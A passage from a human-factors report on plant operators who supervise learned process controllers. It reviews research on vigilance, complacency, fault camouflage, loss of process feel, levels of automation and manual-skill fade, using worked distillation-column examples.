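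He also wanted benchmarks that a plant could compare with its own recorded data, such as the number of control actions an operator makes. These would be useful where a learned controller has removed most of those actions, because a plant normally gets warnings when operators have too much to do but not when they have too little. But Emerson described a hypothesis and a method, so the article isn't evidence that the curve exists or of where it peaks. Benchmarks from students would also need checking with experienced operators, and the Center planned follow-on work to adapt them.

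### A test with control-room gauges

*Detection Tasks In Nuclear Power Plant Operation* (Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and Mercado, 2016) looked for the vigilance decrement in a simulated nuclear control room. It compared three tasks from an emergency procedure: checking an instrument once, operating a control, and watching for changes. The watching task produced the highest subjective workload and distress. Detection declined within five-minute steps, much sooner than the half hour in Mackworth's study.

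*Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF)* (Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2023), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes an experiment by the same university group with the same three tasks. After about two hours of training, 152 students took the role of a reactor operator. In each watching step, they had to find a gauge and monitor it for five minutes, clicking a button whenever its level changed. The level changed at random 12 times a minute, and each student completed four steps.

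Students who used a desktop display with a mouse responded correctly to 65% of the changes and missed 28%. With a large touchscreen, which they had to stand at, they responded correctly to 48% and missed 43%. These figures are averages, so they don't show a decline over time. The evidence for that decline is in the 2016 paper.

The students' ratings give some support to the effort theory. On a workload questionnaire after each task, they scored watching at 38.8 and each of the other two tasks at about 34, and the difference was especially large for frustration. But in quick ratings during the tasks, they rated checking as slightly harder than watching.

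Watching a gauge is closer to a board operator's work than watching a clock pointer, but it is still far from supervising a learned controller. The participants were novices, and they knew that something would happen every few seconds. At 12 changes a minute, the gauge would change 1.44 million times in 2,000 hours, while a good controller might fail once in that time. The experiment shows that people can miss a large share of changes on a gauge even when they have practised and are looking for them, but we can't infer from it what share of controller faults an experienced operator would miss.

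### Operators who go looking for information

Control-room operators normally do more than watch one gauge. Roth, in *'Finishing the Interface Design'*, notes that people often assume that normal operation is calm and that monitoring it resembles a vigilance task. She and her colleagues observed operators at nuclear plants. Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000), in *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye*, report studies at two plants with different control-room interfaces. Monitoring was difficult for much the same reasons at both plants, and operators at both had developed strategies to make it easier.

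Operators who invent such strategies choose what to look at rather than just waiting for a signal, and to choose well they have to know what the plant is likely to do next. This is good evidence against using Mackworth's curve to forecast an operator's performance from hour to hour. However, field studies of this kind describe how people monitor, and they don't show how many faults the operators missed. The operators in these studies were also running nuclear plants in the 1990s, without a learned controller making most of the decisions.

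Hancock (2013), in *In Search of Vigilance*, argues that laboratory experimenters partly create the vigilance decrement by forcing people to monitor something. He would rather say that people become more "invigilant" under that imposed task than that a capacity runs down. A company that gives an operator nothing to do but watch has imposed much the same task. On his account, a plant interpreting a missed fault should look less at the operator's weakness and more at whoever designed the job, but the fault is no less likely to be missed.

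Combining watching with other work can help people stay vigilant. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, considers people who supervise drones while doing other tasks. Switching between tasks might let a tired mental resource recover, as when someone rests their visual attention while listening to a message. In an earlier experiment by Parsons and colleagues, a scenario that combined detection with action eliminated the decline in vigilance over time.

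The field studies are probably the better guide to a busy day, when an operator answers the radio, enters setpoints and discusses repairs. The laboratory results are more relevant to a quiet night when the controller has wide closed-loop authority. The operator then no longer does many of the tasks that used to break up the watch, and has less reason to predict what the column will do next.

### One fault in 2,000 hours

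Laboratory signals are frequent because experimenters need enough of them to measure. Suppose instead that a learned controller develops one fault per 2,000 running hours and the unit runs day and night. A fault then occurs about every 83 days. If four operators share the board equally, each is on duty for a quarter of the faults, or about one every eleven months.

If the faults come at random, an operator has about a one-in-three chance of meeting none in a year. If there are five equally common types of fault, each operator meets a given type about once every four and a half years. If the controller were ten times as reliable, the average time between faults for each operator would rise from eleven months to about nine years. Operators therefore have little chance to learn from experience what a failing controller looks like, and that chance shrinks as the controller improves.

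When faults are rare, a suspicion is also more likely to be wrong. Suppose the operator checks the controller every ten minutes and each fault is visible in only one check. The operator then makes 12,000 checks for each real fault. At the 5% false-alarm rate shown in the table above for the start of the watch, they would wrongly suspect the controller about 600 times per fault, or more than three times in a 12-hour shift.

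In signal detection theory, the criterion that minimises the expected harm from mistakes is *c* = ln(*R/M*)/*d′*, where *R* is the number of normal checks per fault and *M* is how many times worse it is to miss a fault than to raise a false alarm. With a *d′* of 2.68 and both mistakes equally bad, the best criterion is so strict that the operator catches only about 1.5% of faults. If a miss is 1,000 times worse, an operator using the best criterion catches about 66% and raises one false alarm for every 14 hours on the board. Many real faults stay visible for longer than one check, so the operator has more chances to catch them, but the direction of the effect is the same. An operator who seldom questions a reliable controller may be responding reasonably to experience and still miss most of its faults.

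Experiments support the idea that people respond to rarity this way. In a 1969 study that Klein and Feltmate describe, Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of events that were targets from 2% to 36%. When targets were more common, people reported more real targets but also raised more false alarms. Craig later analysed 30 published studies and concluded that observers overestimate how often signals occur at first, then report fewer to match the true rate. An operator who matched a rate of one fault in 12,000 checks would report almost nothing, although this extrapolates far beyond Baddeley and Colquhoun's study, where even the rarest targets were 240 times as common.

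Bainbridge warned against making the controller fail more often on purpose to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting it. Other proposals, such as brief returns to manual operation, give operators more to do without making the controller less reliable.

### Complacency

Complacency means checking an automatic system less than its reliability warrants. It concerns how people divide their attention when they believe something else is already monitoring the process, so it differs from the vigilance decrement, which appears even when people watch a clock with no automation. Rare checking alone doesn't prove complacency, because a very reliable controller may need few checks. Judging whether an operator is complacent requires an estimate of how often the controller fails and how serious the failures are.

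*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment, in which 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. The participants steered by hand and managed fuel while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

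For some participants, the routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it detected) stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures than people with variable reliability. High reliability alone can't explain the difference, because the constant group included people whose routine worked poorly. People seem to have monitored the routine less closely once its performance was predictable.

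When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability was constant. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on competing tasks. This partly conflicts with the underload theory, according to which extra work should help a bored observer. Both could be true if extra tasks keep people alert but also give them other things to look at.

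The result is a reason for caution about giving each control-room operator more units. An operator with one column and little else to do resembles the participants who only monitored, while an operator with three units is closer to those who also had to steer and manage fuel. The comparison is loose, because the sessions lasted half an hour and contained repeated failures, whereas an operator might supervise a learned controller for months without seeing it fail.

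A learned controller can also seem more consistently reliable than it is. It may perform well on the usual feeds and badly on one that arrives twice a year. Most operators would see only the good stretches and form their habits during them.

Bainbridge expected operators to stop monitoring automatic equipment effectively once it had worked acceptably for a long time. Making operators keep a log is a common way to enforce attention, but she noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A signed log of the controller's setpoints is therefore weak evidence that someone has checked them.

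None of these experiments used a learned controller. They give good reason to expect that operators will check less as months pass without a failure, but they don't show how much less.

### How good control hides trouble

Even an attentive operator can miss some faults because the control system counteracts the changes they cause. Bainbridge called this "camouflage," and it hides any trend until the problem is beyond the system's control.

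Suppose a heat exchanger cools the acetone product from the example column, and a temperature loop adjusts the cooling water. Deposits gradually build up inside the exchanger (fouling), so it transfers less heat. To keep the product at its setpoint, the loop has to open the water valve another 0.5 percentage points each day. The valve starts at 60% and reaches 100% after 80 days, and the temperature trend stays flat the whole time. On day 81 the valve can't open any further, so the product starts to warm up.

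An operator who watches only the temperature sees 80 good days followed by a sudden problem. Of the displayed variables, the valve opening (the loop's output) would reveal the fouling, as long as the trend covers several weeks. The valve opens by only a quarter of a point over a 12-hour shift, which normal adjustments would hide, but by 15 points over 30 days. The operator would also have to compare days with similar production, because a higher product flow needs more cooling too.

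If a hot day required this exchanger's valve to open nine percentage points further, as warmer cooling water did in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulation, the valve would be fully open on day 62 instead of day 80. The operator might blame the weather, which would be only part of the cause.

A person controlling the valve by hand would have had to open it a little further every day or two and would probably have wondered why. Bainbridge observed that manual operators notice abnormal behaviour in the variables they use for control, though they may be just as poor as operators who only monitor at noticing changes in others. The base layer already removes this clue by moving the valve automatically, and a learned controller that also chooses setpoints can remove more. It might reduce the column's feed as cooling becomes scarce, so the valve opening levels off too. The clue is then a slow fall in production,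 which could easily be mistaken for a commercial decision.

Bainbridge proposed that automatic systems should also monitor the variables they adjust for unusual movements, and should fail obviously. For the exchanger, software could compare each week's average valve opening with the previous week's at the same production rate. It would detect a rise of 3.5 points long before a temperature alarm could sound.

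This check would not catch every hidden fault. If the temperature sensor slowly drifts low, the loop responds by closing the water valve. The displayed temperature stays at its setpoint while the real one rises. The valve trend moves, but in the direction that suggests a cleaner exchanger. To find this fault, the operator needs a measurement that doesn't depend on the same sensor, such as a second thermometer on the product line.

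## How operators lose track of the plant's state and responses

A second thermometer helps only if the operator has some reason to doubt the first one. The doubt often starts as a sense that the plant isn't behaving as it should. That sense is part of process feel, which is the operator's current knowledge of the plant's state, expectation of where it is heading, and sense of how strongly and how late it will respond to an adjustment. An operator can lose one of these and keep the others.

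### State, direction and response

Knowing the plant's present state takes more than reading the numbers on the screen. The display for the example column may show 331 K at the top tray, but a well-informed operator also knows that the feed has contained less acetone since the morning, the reflux valve is further open than usual, and a field operator has isolated the spare pump for repair.

An operator who knows the plant's current state and how it is changing can forecast where it will go. If the reflux drum holds 24 kmol and loses 4 kmol an hour, it will reach the bottom of its permitted range, 16 kmol, in two hours. A forecast also lets the operator notice when something expected fails to happen. Gawron (2019), in *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of research on failure detection, describes a 1968 study of pilots whose autopilot failed during simulated landing approaches. The pilots missed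 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped controlling, but only 5 of 216 in which it began to drift. When an autopilot stops controlling, nothing changes at first, so the pilot has to notice a missing correction. A learned controller that froze at its last setpoints would likewise cause no visible change until the feed changed.

The sense of response concerns what a move will do. Engineers often approximate it with three numbers:

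*Δy(t) = G Δu [1 − e^(−(t − D)/T)]* for times *t* later than *D*

*Δu* is the size of the move and *Δy* is the change it causes. *G* is the process gain, the eventual effect per unit of move. *D* is the delay before the effect begins, and *T* sets how slowly it then builds.

Suppose that lowering the top-tray setpoint by 1 K eventually raises the acetone's purity by 0.8 percentage points, with a delay of 10 minutes and a *T* of 20 minutes. If an operator lowers the setpoint by 0.5 K, purity doesn't change for the first 10 minutes. It has risen by about 0.25 points after 30 minutes and 0.38 after 70, and it eventually settles 0.4 points higher. An operator who expects the full effect within 15 minutes sees a rise of less than 0.1 points, lowers the setpoint by another 0.5 K and ends up with twice the intended change. The gain, delay and *T* also vary with the feed and the condition of the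 equipment, so an operator's past experience may be a poor guide to how the plant will respond now.

Operators need time to build up their knowledge of the plant's state. Bainbridge wrote that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In her account, they used the time to make predictions and decisions that would be useful later, including decisions about their own next actions, rather than to memorise readings. She gave no figures for how many operators did this, but the habit makes sense only if the display leaves out something they need.

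An operator who arrives early at a manually run column can watch a colleague adjust it and ask why. If a learned controller has been making the adjustments all night, the colleague may not know the reasons for them.

### What people learn by making a move

When operators adjust the plant themselves, they know what they changed and can compare the plant's response with what they expected. If purity rises by 0.2 points instead of the expected 0.4, the feed may have changed, or the column may respond more weakly than it did last week.

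Someone watching a controller also sees moves and results, but they are hard to interpret because the controller moves in response to disturbances. Suppose the feed becomes leaner, which by itself would reduce purity by 1 point. The controller lowers the top-tray setpoint by 1 K, which recovers 0.8 points. The trend display shows the setpoint down 1 K and purity down 0.2 points. A watcher who relied on the trend alone would conclude that lowering the setpoint slightly reduces purity, when it actually increases it.

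If the controller cancels a share *s* of each disturbance and the true gain is *G*, an operator watching the trends would infer a gain of −*G*(1 − *s*)/*s*. At *s* = 0.8, the inferred gain has the wrong sign and a quarter of the true size. At *s* = 1, purity never moves, so the setpoint seems to have no effect. The better the controller is, the less an operator can learn about how the column responds by watching normal operation. Engineers who build models for MPC have the same problem, which is one reason they make deliberate test moves.

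Trained operators can usually still predict the direction of a column's response to a setpoint change, because they know how distillation works. They are more likely to lose their sense of how large the response will be and how long it will take. Operators running the column manually usually can't see the effect of a setpoint change in isolation either, since they too tend to make it because something has disturbed the column. But they know why they made the change, and they can hold everything else still while they wait for the result, which a controller that moves five setpoints every minute never does.

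### People trained to control and people trained to watch

In *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (1982), Kessel and Wickens tested whether controlling a system makes people better at noticing when it changes. Their earlier conference report, *The Internal Model*, appears to cover the same experiment in more detail.

Eighteen male students either used a control stick to keep a cursor on a moving target or watched an autopilot do it. Four to six times in each 150-second trial, the researchers changed how the cursor responded, and students pressed a trigger when they noticed. Normally the stick mostly set the cursor's speed. After the change, it mostly set the cursor's acceleration, so the cursor tended to keep moving and needed earlier correction. Because students had to detect a change in how the system responded to control, the experiment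 is more relevant to an operator's feel for a process than one in which they watch for a flashing light.

One group controlled the cursor for three days and then monitored the autopilot for three. A second group did the reverse. A third monitored throughout, to test whether extra time with the equipment alone would improve performance.

Students who controlled the cursor detected the changes faster and more accurately than those who watched. Students who had controlled it first also monitored better than students who began as monitors. The third group gained no such benefit from three days of earlier monitoring, so familiarity with the equipment doesn't explain the result. Earlier monitoring gave new controllers a small advantage, but it disappeared by their second day of testing and the overall difference was not statistically reliable. Kessel and Wickens concluded that monitors with manual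 experience rely on different perceptual cues from monitors without it.

This is good evidence that watching an automatic system is a poor way to learn how it responds. Its relevance to a control room is less certain. The students got feedback within seconds and could feel the stick in their hands, and the researchers thought this feeling explained much of the advantage. A board operator who types in a setpoint gets no such cue. However, Gawron reports that detection did not get worse when Kessel and Wickens removed the stick's resistance in a 1978 experiment. The resistance was evidently not essential, though the students could still sense where they had moved the stick.

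Ephrath and Curry found the opposite in a study of 15 professional pilots, who flew simulated landings without visibility while automation controlled all, some or none of the axes of movement. The pilots took longer to detect a failure when they were steering the failed axis by hand, and the only failures they missed were on manually controlled axes. Rouse suggested in 1981 that both results could be right. In his account, manual control helps people detect failures when it provides useful cues and leaves them enough spare attention to use them, but otherwise it just adds work.

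If Rouse was right, the benefit of manual operation depends on the operator's workload. An operator who changes a few setpoints an hour on a stable column has time to compare each result with the prediction. But during an upset, an operator holding several loops in manual is like the overloaded pilots and may miss a fault in one of those loops.

Making people work through a diagnosis may also help. Gawron describes an experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier in which 30 maritime students dealt with disturbances in a ship's systems. Some had to enter values from the affected subsystems into a support system, while others received a fully automatic diagnosis. The advice was the same, but students with the automatic diagnosis took more incorrect actions. When the researchers removed both aids, the students who had entered values approached problems in a more structured way. This task is closer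 to advisory mode than cursor tracking is. The results suggest that what operators must do before receiving a recommendation can matter as much as the recommendation's quality.

### Recovery after different levels of automation

Psychologists call people "out of the loop" when they no longer take part directly in controlling a system. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes "out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity" as a loss of both manual skills and situation awareness. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening in a system, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. It covers the first two parts of process feel but not the sense of how strongly the plant will respond to a control move.

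In 1995, Endsley and Kiris studied people whose navigation task an expert system had partly or fully taken over. When the system failed, people with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions. How much awareness participants lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. The researchers thought the most likely cause of this loss was a shift from active to passive processing, meaning that people who no longer worked out the answer themselves understood the situation less well.

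Kaber and Endsley's 1997 paper for process-safety engineers, *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describes a later experiment that complicates this account. Thirty students eliminated coloured boxes that moved towards the centre of a screen. The experiment used ten levels of automation, each dividing the work differently between student and computer. Three times in each failure trial, the automation stopped and the student had to work manually for a minute.

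Students recovered most slowly, and handled fewer boxes afterwards, when they had been working at levels that let them queue targets in advance. The researchers thought that these students were concentrating on future targets and ignoring the present. Students recovered better when they had to act on one target at a time. But people can understand a situation well and still be slow to take over. One of the two levels with poor recovery was also among those where students best understood their priorities and progress, apparently because the computer selected the options, which gave them more time to look.

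Kaber and Endsley expected their findings to apply to refineries and nuclear plants but tested neither. On the example column, the closest equivalent to queuing might be giving the controller limits and production targets for the whole night. An operator who does this may know the plan for the column at 4 a.m. better than its current condition. This is only an analogy, since the boxes had no delays or interactions like those in a distillation column.

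### Does more automation make failures worse?

One answer to this question is the lumberjack effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder. On this view, a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. DOA rises when automation takes over more of a task, or moves on from gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies and defend it against later criticism.

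The meta-analysis used Kendall's *τ*, which measures how closely two rankings agree. Apart from a correction for ties, *τ* = (*C* − *D*)/*N*, where *N* is the number of pairs of conditions in an experiment, *C* is the number of pairs in which the more automated condition scored higher, and *D* is the number in which it scored lower. Three degrees of automation give three pairs, and if performance falls with each increase in automation, *τ* is −1.

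| Outcome as automation increases | Studies | Average *τ* |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

These averages support the lumberjack effect, but the results after a breakdown varied between studies. Five of the nine studies found worse manual performance with more automation, three found essentially no relationship and one found an improvement. Endsley and Kiris's experiment scored −0.84, and the one with the thirty students scored 0.03. The researchers gave conditions different ranks only when the difference was statistically significant, so *τ* measures how consistently performance fell, not how far, and even a small fall can score −1.

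Six studies covered the step from analysing information to selecting actions, which is roughly the step from a better display to advisory mode. Only two of them measured manual performance after a breakdown, for which *τ* was −0.90. Two studies are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result is a reason to investigate this step in plants. Students took part in most of the 18 studies, and only three used experts.

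Jamieson and Skraaning had already doubted such predictions, arguing that simple and complex systems differ in kind. They had been studying automation in nuclear control-room simulators for years, and their 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, list studies going back to 1997.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports a test for the lumberjack effect among licensed nuclear crews. The crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole control room. They worked manually and with a computerised procedure system at three degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with automation, the reverse of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The expected effects on workload and on performance during a failure did not appear.

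Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their most important objection was that the computerised procedures kept working when a valve in the plant's pressure-relief system stuck open. The lumberjack effect is about people who lose their automation or receive wrong output from it. Crews with a working aid might well handle a stuck valve better, but that wouldn't show how they would cope without the aid.

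They also criticised the study for measuring situation awareness by asking crews which process variables were important. An operator can know that the drum level matters without knowing that it is falling. The crews' own ratings did suggest more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, though Jamieson and Skraaning gave more weight to the objective measures. Another objection was that the study did not measure routine performance. This matters for testing the full theory, but much less for a plant whose operators already know that the controller saves steam.

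Wickens and colleagues also doubted that eight crews per condition were enough to detect a difference. In a simple comparison where the same eight crews work under two conditions, a standard calculation gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the average difference between conditions is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of that difference across crews. The study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that null results are still informative and that they suspected any effects outside the laboratory were trivially small. They later argued that researchers define automation failure too narrowly, because automation often goes wrong when something it relies on, such as a sensor, fails.

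Both kinds of failure happen in process plants. If a reflux valve sticks while the learned controller is still running, the situation resembles the nuclear experiment, whose results give some reason to hope that automation will not make the operator worse at handling it. The comparison is imperfect because a procedure system follows written steps that the crew can read, whereas a learned controller may respond to a stuck valve by moving several other setpoints. If the controller stops or makes bad moves, the laboratory studies are more relevant, but their participants were mostly students who had used the automation for hours rather than months.

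The evidence makes it reasonable to expect some loss when a controller takes over the choice of moves, but gives no basis for predicting its size on a particular unit. Johnson (2025) still cites the meta-analysis as showing clear trade-offs, which is too strong for process plants. The null result from the nuclear simulator doesn't justify assuming that trained operators are immune, because the crews never had to work without the automation after relying on it.

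### What a learned controller may add

These experiments used other kinds of automation, so any effects specific to learned controllers are inferred from how these controllers work, from Bainbridge's argument and from the few reports of operators' reactions.

A learned controller may combine moves in ways that no operator would. An operator on the example column might deal with warm cooling water by reducing the feed and waiting. A policy trained to save steam might instead raise the pressure setpoint, lower the bottom temperature and let the drum level rise, all within a few minutes. Each move could make sense in combination with the others but look wrong by itself. Unfamiliar valve movements prompted the ENEOS operators' telephone calls. Operators who can't tell an unfamiliar good move from a bad one lose one way of noticing that something is wrong. They also become less able to predict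 where the plant is heading, since that depends partly on what the controller will do next.

The controller's next moves are harder to predict when it has no plan to display. Suppose it lowers the top-tray setpoint from 331 to 330 K. An MPC forecast would show whether the setpoint is due to return to 331 K within the hour or continue down to 328 K, but a trained policy typically returns only the next move. Some training methods also produce an estimate of the future score, but an operator can't work out the temperature at noon from that one number. Engineers can produce a forecast by running the policy forward in a simulator, and better displays may help operators use it, but the forecast can be only as accurate as the simulator.

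Bainbridge thought that if operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and criteria they can follow, at a rate they can follow, even if another method would be more efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace it back to where they disagree. She added that if a company uses the computer because human judgement isn't good enough for the task, it is unclear whose decision should win when the operator and the computer disagree. This applies especially to a learned policy that a plant adopted because it found better moves than the staff did.

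The difference from MPC is partly one of degree, though, since operators also switch MPC off when they don't understand its moves. Operators may also become familiar with a trained policy that stays fixed. If it usually raises the pressure setpoint when cooling water is warm, they can learn this by watching. But they learn how the policy usually acts in the conditions they have seen, and may not learn how strongly the column responds to a move.

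Retraining can make even that knowledge out of date. Suppose operators have learned that a rising pressure setpoint means cooling is short. Engineers then retrain the policy on new data, and it now responds to warm cooling water by reducing the feed instead. The column hasn't changed, but a steady pressure setpoint no longer indicates that cooling is adequate, and operators may be wrongly reassured by it. Retuning MPC can also change its behaviour, but engineers can usually say which limit, weight or model they altered. Retraining a neural network can change thousands of its internal values at once, leaving engineers with no short list of changes to give the next shift.

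Gawron describes four experiments from 1986 in which people played a simple collision-avoidance game with automation. They performed worse when they had to predict and adapt to the automation's actions than when it adapted to theirs. This is indirect evidence about process plants, because the task was a game and the automation was not a learned controller. But an operator whose controller changes with every update also has to keep predicting and adapting to its actions, with far fewer chances than the players had to see whether a prediction was right.

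## How quickly manual-control skill fades

An operator who can't tell whether a learned controller is acting sensibly can switch it off and run the column manually, but this helps only if the operator can still run it well. Engineers have suspected for years that manual skill fades when a controller runs the column. Few people have measured how fast it fades, and most of the measurements come from laboratories.

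### What the skill consists of

To run the example column with the controller off, the operator has to judge the size and timing of each move, do some jobs in the right order, and work out what is wrong when the readings look odd.

The importance of timing can be easy to underestimate. Suppose two operators want to raise the acetone's purity by 0.8 percentage points, and both know that they need to lower the top-tray setpoint by 1 K. As before, the effect starts after 10 minutes and builds slowly. The operator who is in practice makes a single move and waits. The other is rusty and has forgotten how slowly the column responds, so checks the purity every 15 minutes and moves the setpoint enough to close the remaining gap, as though all earlier moves had already taken full effect.

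| Time since the first move | Gain in purity, operator in practice | Gain in purity, rusty operator |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.51 points | 0.64 points |
| 60 minutes | 0.73 points | 1.28 points |
| 90 minutes | 0.79 points | 0.90 points |
| 120 minutes | 0.80 points | 0.51 points |

After an hour, the rusty operator has overshot the target by 60%. After two hours and eight moves, the purity is 0.3 points too low and the swings continue.

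Bainbridge described the same contrast in real operators, citing Edwards and Lees (1974). When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make as few adjustments as possible and the output changes smoothly and quickly. With inexperienced operators, the output oscillates around the target. Bainbridge thought disuse particularly damages the fine judgement of gain and timing, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a novice again.

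Oscillation also makes faults harder to find, because an operator who is out of practice can't easily tell whether a swing in purity comes from a fault in the column or a mistake in their last move. Bainbridge added that correcting poor moves takes extra work, often when the process already needs unusual handling.

Operators who know they are rusty can guard against mistakes by making one small move at a time and waiting for the result. On this column, 95% of the effect of one setpoint change appears within 70 minutes. If the other four setpoints responded at the same speed, adjusting all five in turn would take nearly six hours. That may be acceptable during steady operation, but it is too slow for an upset.

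The order of steps matters for jobs such as starting the spare reflux pump, where the field operator has to open the suction valve before the pump runs. If the operator forgets the order, a written procedure can supply it, provided someone has time to read it. Diagnosis is harder to write down. Rising column pressure could mean warm cooling water, too much steam or a faulty pressure sensor, and an operator who picks the wrong explanation may choose the wrong response, even if they carry it out correctly.

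### What engineers noticed with MPC off

The oldest evidence is anecdotal. In Control Global's *Vestiges of ‘The Right Stuff’* (2023), columnist John Rezabek recalls that as MPC spread through refineries, a few people found their staff "noticeably less adept" at running complex units when it was offline. These units included the crude tower, the large column that separates crude oil into products. This agrees with McCormick's remark that operators quickly lose their feel for how far to move variables.

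Dave Strobhar, who founded the human-factors firm Beville Engineering and the Center for Operator Performance, had heard similar reports for more than a decade. In Chemical Processing's *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* (2023), he quotes an operator as saying that "APC makes good operators better and bad operators worse." Some companies were worried enough to turn APC off for a week at a time, based only on a gut feeling.

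These reports come from people who know the work well, but they can't separate skill fade from other causes of poor manual control. Advanced process control is often switched off because an instrument has failed or the unit is behaving strangely, so a crew may struggle partly because the unit has become harder to run. Crews also change over the years, so a manager who remembers better manual operation may be remembering different operators.

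### The debutaniser experiment

The Center for Operator Performance commissioned James Henry, who also planned the workload study at Lamar University, to test the suspicion. Strobhar described the results to Chemical Processing. Henry trained engineering students to run a debutaniser through a distributed control system, the type of computer system that board operators use. He trained them for about three weeks, until they reached a reasonable level that they could sustain. He then grouped them by how long they would run the column with APC on and with it off.

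After one week with APC on, the students had lost about 10% of their skill. After two continuous weeks, their accuracy had fallen from about 60% to about 30%. Students who spent three to six weeks with APC on did no worse than those who spent two.

The equipment was probably realistic. Henry told Emerson that the workload study would use a first-principles simulation, which calculates the column's behaviour from physical laws. He pointed out that researchers can't cause an upset in a working plant to study the response. The APC experiment also used a debutaniser, so it may have run on the same simulation.

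The numbers need more caution because they come from a trade interview rather than a research report, and Strobhar doesn't say how many students there were or how Henry scored accuracy. If accuracy means the share of correct actions, the students' errors rose from 40% to 70%, but if it means how often they kept the column within some tolerance, their actions could have changed much less.

It is also unclear what the students did while APC was on. Strobhar describes a student who hadn't had to interact with the process for two weeks, which might mean the student watched the controller or was away from the simulator altogether. Supervising a real controller involves more than either. The experiment is therefore good evidence that newly learned skill can fade quickly without use, but weaker evidence about how supervising a controller affects that skill.

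### Testing the usual decay curve

Forgetting is often approximated with an exponential curve:

*P(t) = P∞ + (P0 − P∞)e^(−t/τ)*

*P0* is performance when practice stops, *P∞* is the level at which it settles, and *τ* is the time it takes for 63% of the eventual loss to happen. For the students, *P0* is 60% and *P∞* is 30%. If the 10% loss in the first week is a share of their original skill, as Strobhar's wording suggests, accuracy after one week was 54%.

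The curve cannot fit these figures. If *τ* is 4.5 weeks, it passes through 54% after one week but then falls much too slowly. If *τ* is five days, it gets close to the plateau within two weeks but implies that operators lose most of the skill in the first week.

| Weeks with APC on | Reported accuracy | Curve with *τ* = 4.5 weeks | Curve with *τ* = 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
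| 1 | 54% | 54% | 37% |
| 2 | 30% | 49% | 32% |
| 6 | 30% | 38% | 30% |

No other value of *τ* would fit the students' losses. On an exponential curve, each week's loss is the previous week's multiplied by *e^(−1/τ)*, with *τ* in weeks. That factor is always less than 1, so the first week must have the largest loss. But the students lost 6 points in the first week and 24 in the second. Even if Strobhar meant that they lost 10 percentage points in the first week, the second week's loss was still larger, at 20.

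Chance could account for some of this. Because Henry split the students into groups, the scores for one week and two weeks may come from different people. As a hypothetical example, if each group had 10 students whose scores typically varied by 15 points, two groups with the same true skill could easily differ by 10 points. Without the real group sizes and spreads, we can't rule out an ordinary exponential decline.

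The scoring could also have hidden the early loss. Suppose students pass if they keep the column's temperature within 2 K of its target. A student whose error grows from 1 K to 1.8 K still passes, and fails only when the error exceeds 2 K. Skill could then decline steadily while the pass rate barely changed at first and later dropped sharply.

The plateau is harder to interpret than the speed of the decline, because Strobhar doesn't mention any untrained students taking Henry's test. The students who scored 30% had kept a useful part of what they learned if untrained students would have scored 5%, but had lost all of it if untrained students would also have scored 30%.

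Strobhar expects real operators to score higher than students but show a similar pattern, because he has seen this in other studies. The higher scores seem likely, but the two-week timescale may not carry over to operators, because how well people learned a task affects how much of it they lose. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review of skill-retention research, describes a 1968 study of simulated space missions in which a group with 60 training trials lost twice as much skill as a group with 120. Henry's students had three weeks of practice and had reached only 60% accuracy, whereas some operators have run their unit manually for years.

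A loss as large as the students' seems unlikely in experienced operators after a two-week break. Operators on manually run units sometimes take two weeks off, and if they came back with half their accuracy, supervisors would probably have noticed long before plants installed APC. This is only a rough check, because returning operators get a handover and can ask colleagues, which would hide some of the loss.

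### Longer gaps in other tasks

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 178 results from studies that tested people after training and again after a period without practice. They expressed the change as *d*, the average score on the later test minus the average score just after training, all divided by the standard deviation. If scores follow a normal curve, a *d* of −1 means that the average person's score has fallen to about the 16th percentile of the scores just after training.

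| Gap without practice | Results pooled | Average *d* | Average person's new percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | 0.02 | 51st |
| 1–7 days | 89 | −1.01 | 16th |
| 8–14 days | 13 | −1.52 | 6th |
| 15–28 days | 19 | −0.93 | 18th |
| 29–90 days | 33 | −0.65 | 26th |
| 91–180 days | 7 | −1.39 | 8th |
| 181–365 days | 11 | −1.03 | 15th |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 | 10th |

Arthur and colleagues concluded that people lose more skill over longer gaps, and reported a correlation of −0.51 between the gap and the effect size *d* across eight groups. Nearly all of that correlation comes from the same-day group, which contains three results. Without it, the correlation across the remaining seven groups is about −0.07. People tested after a few days had already lost a lot of skill, and those tested after several months had not clearly lost more.

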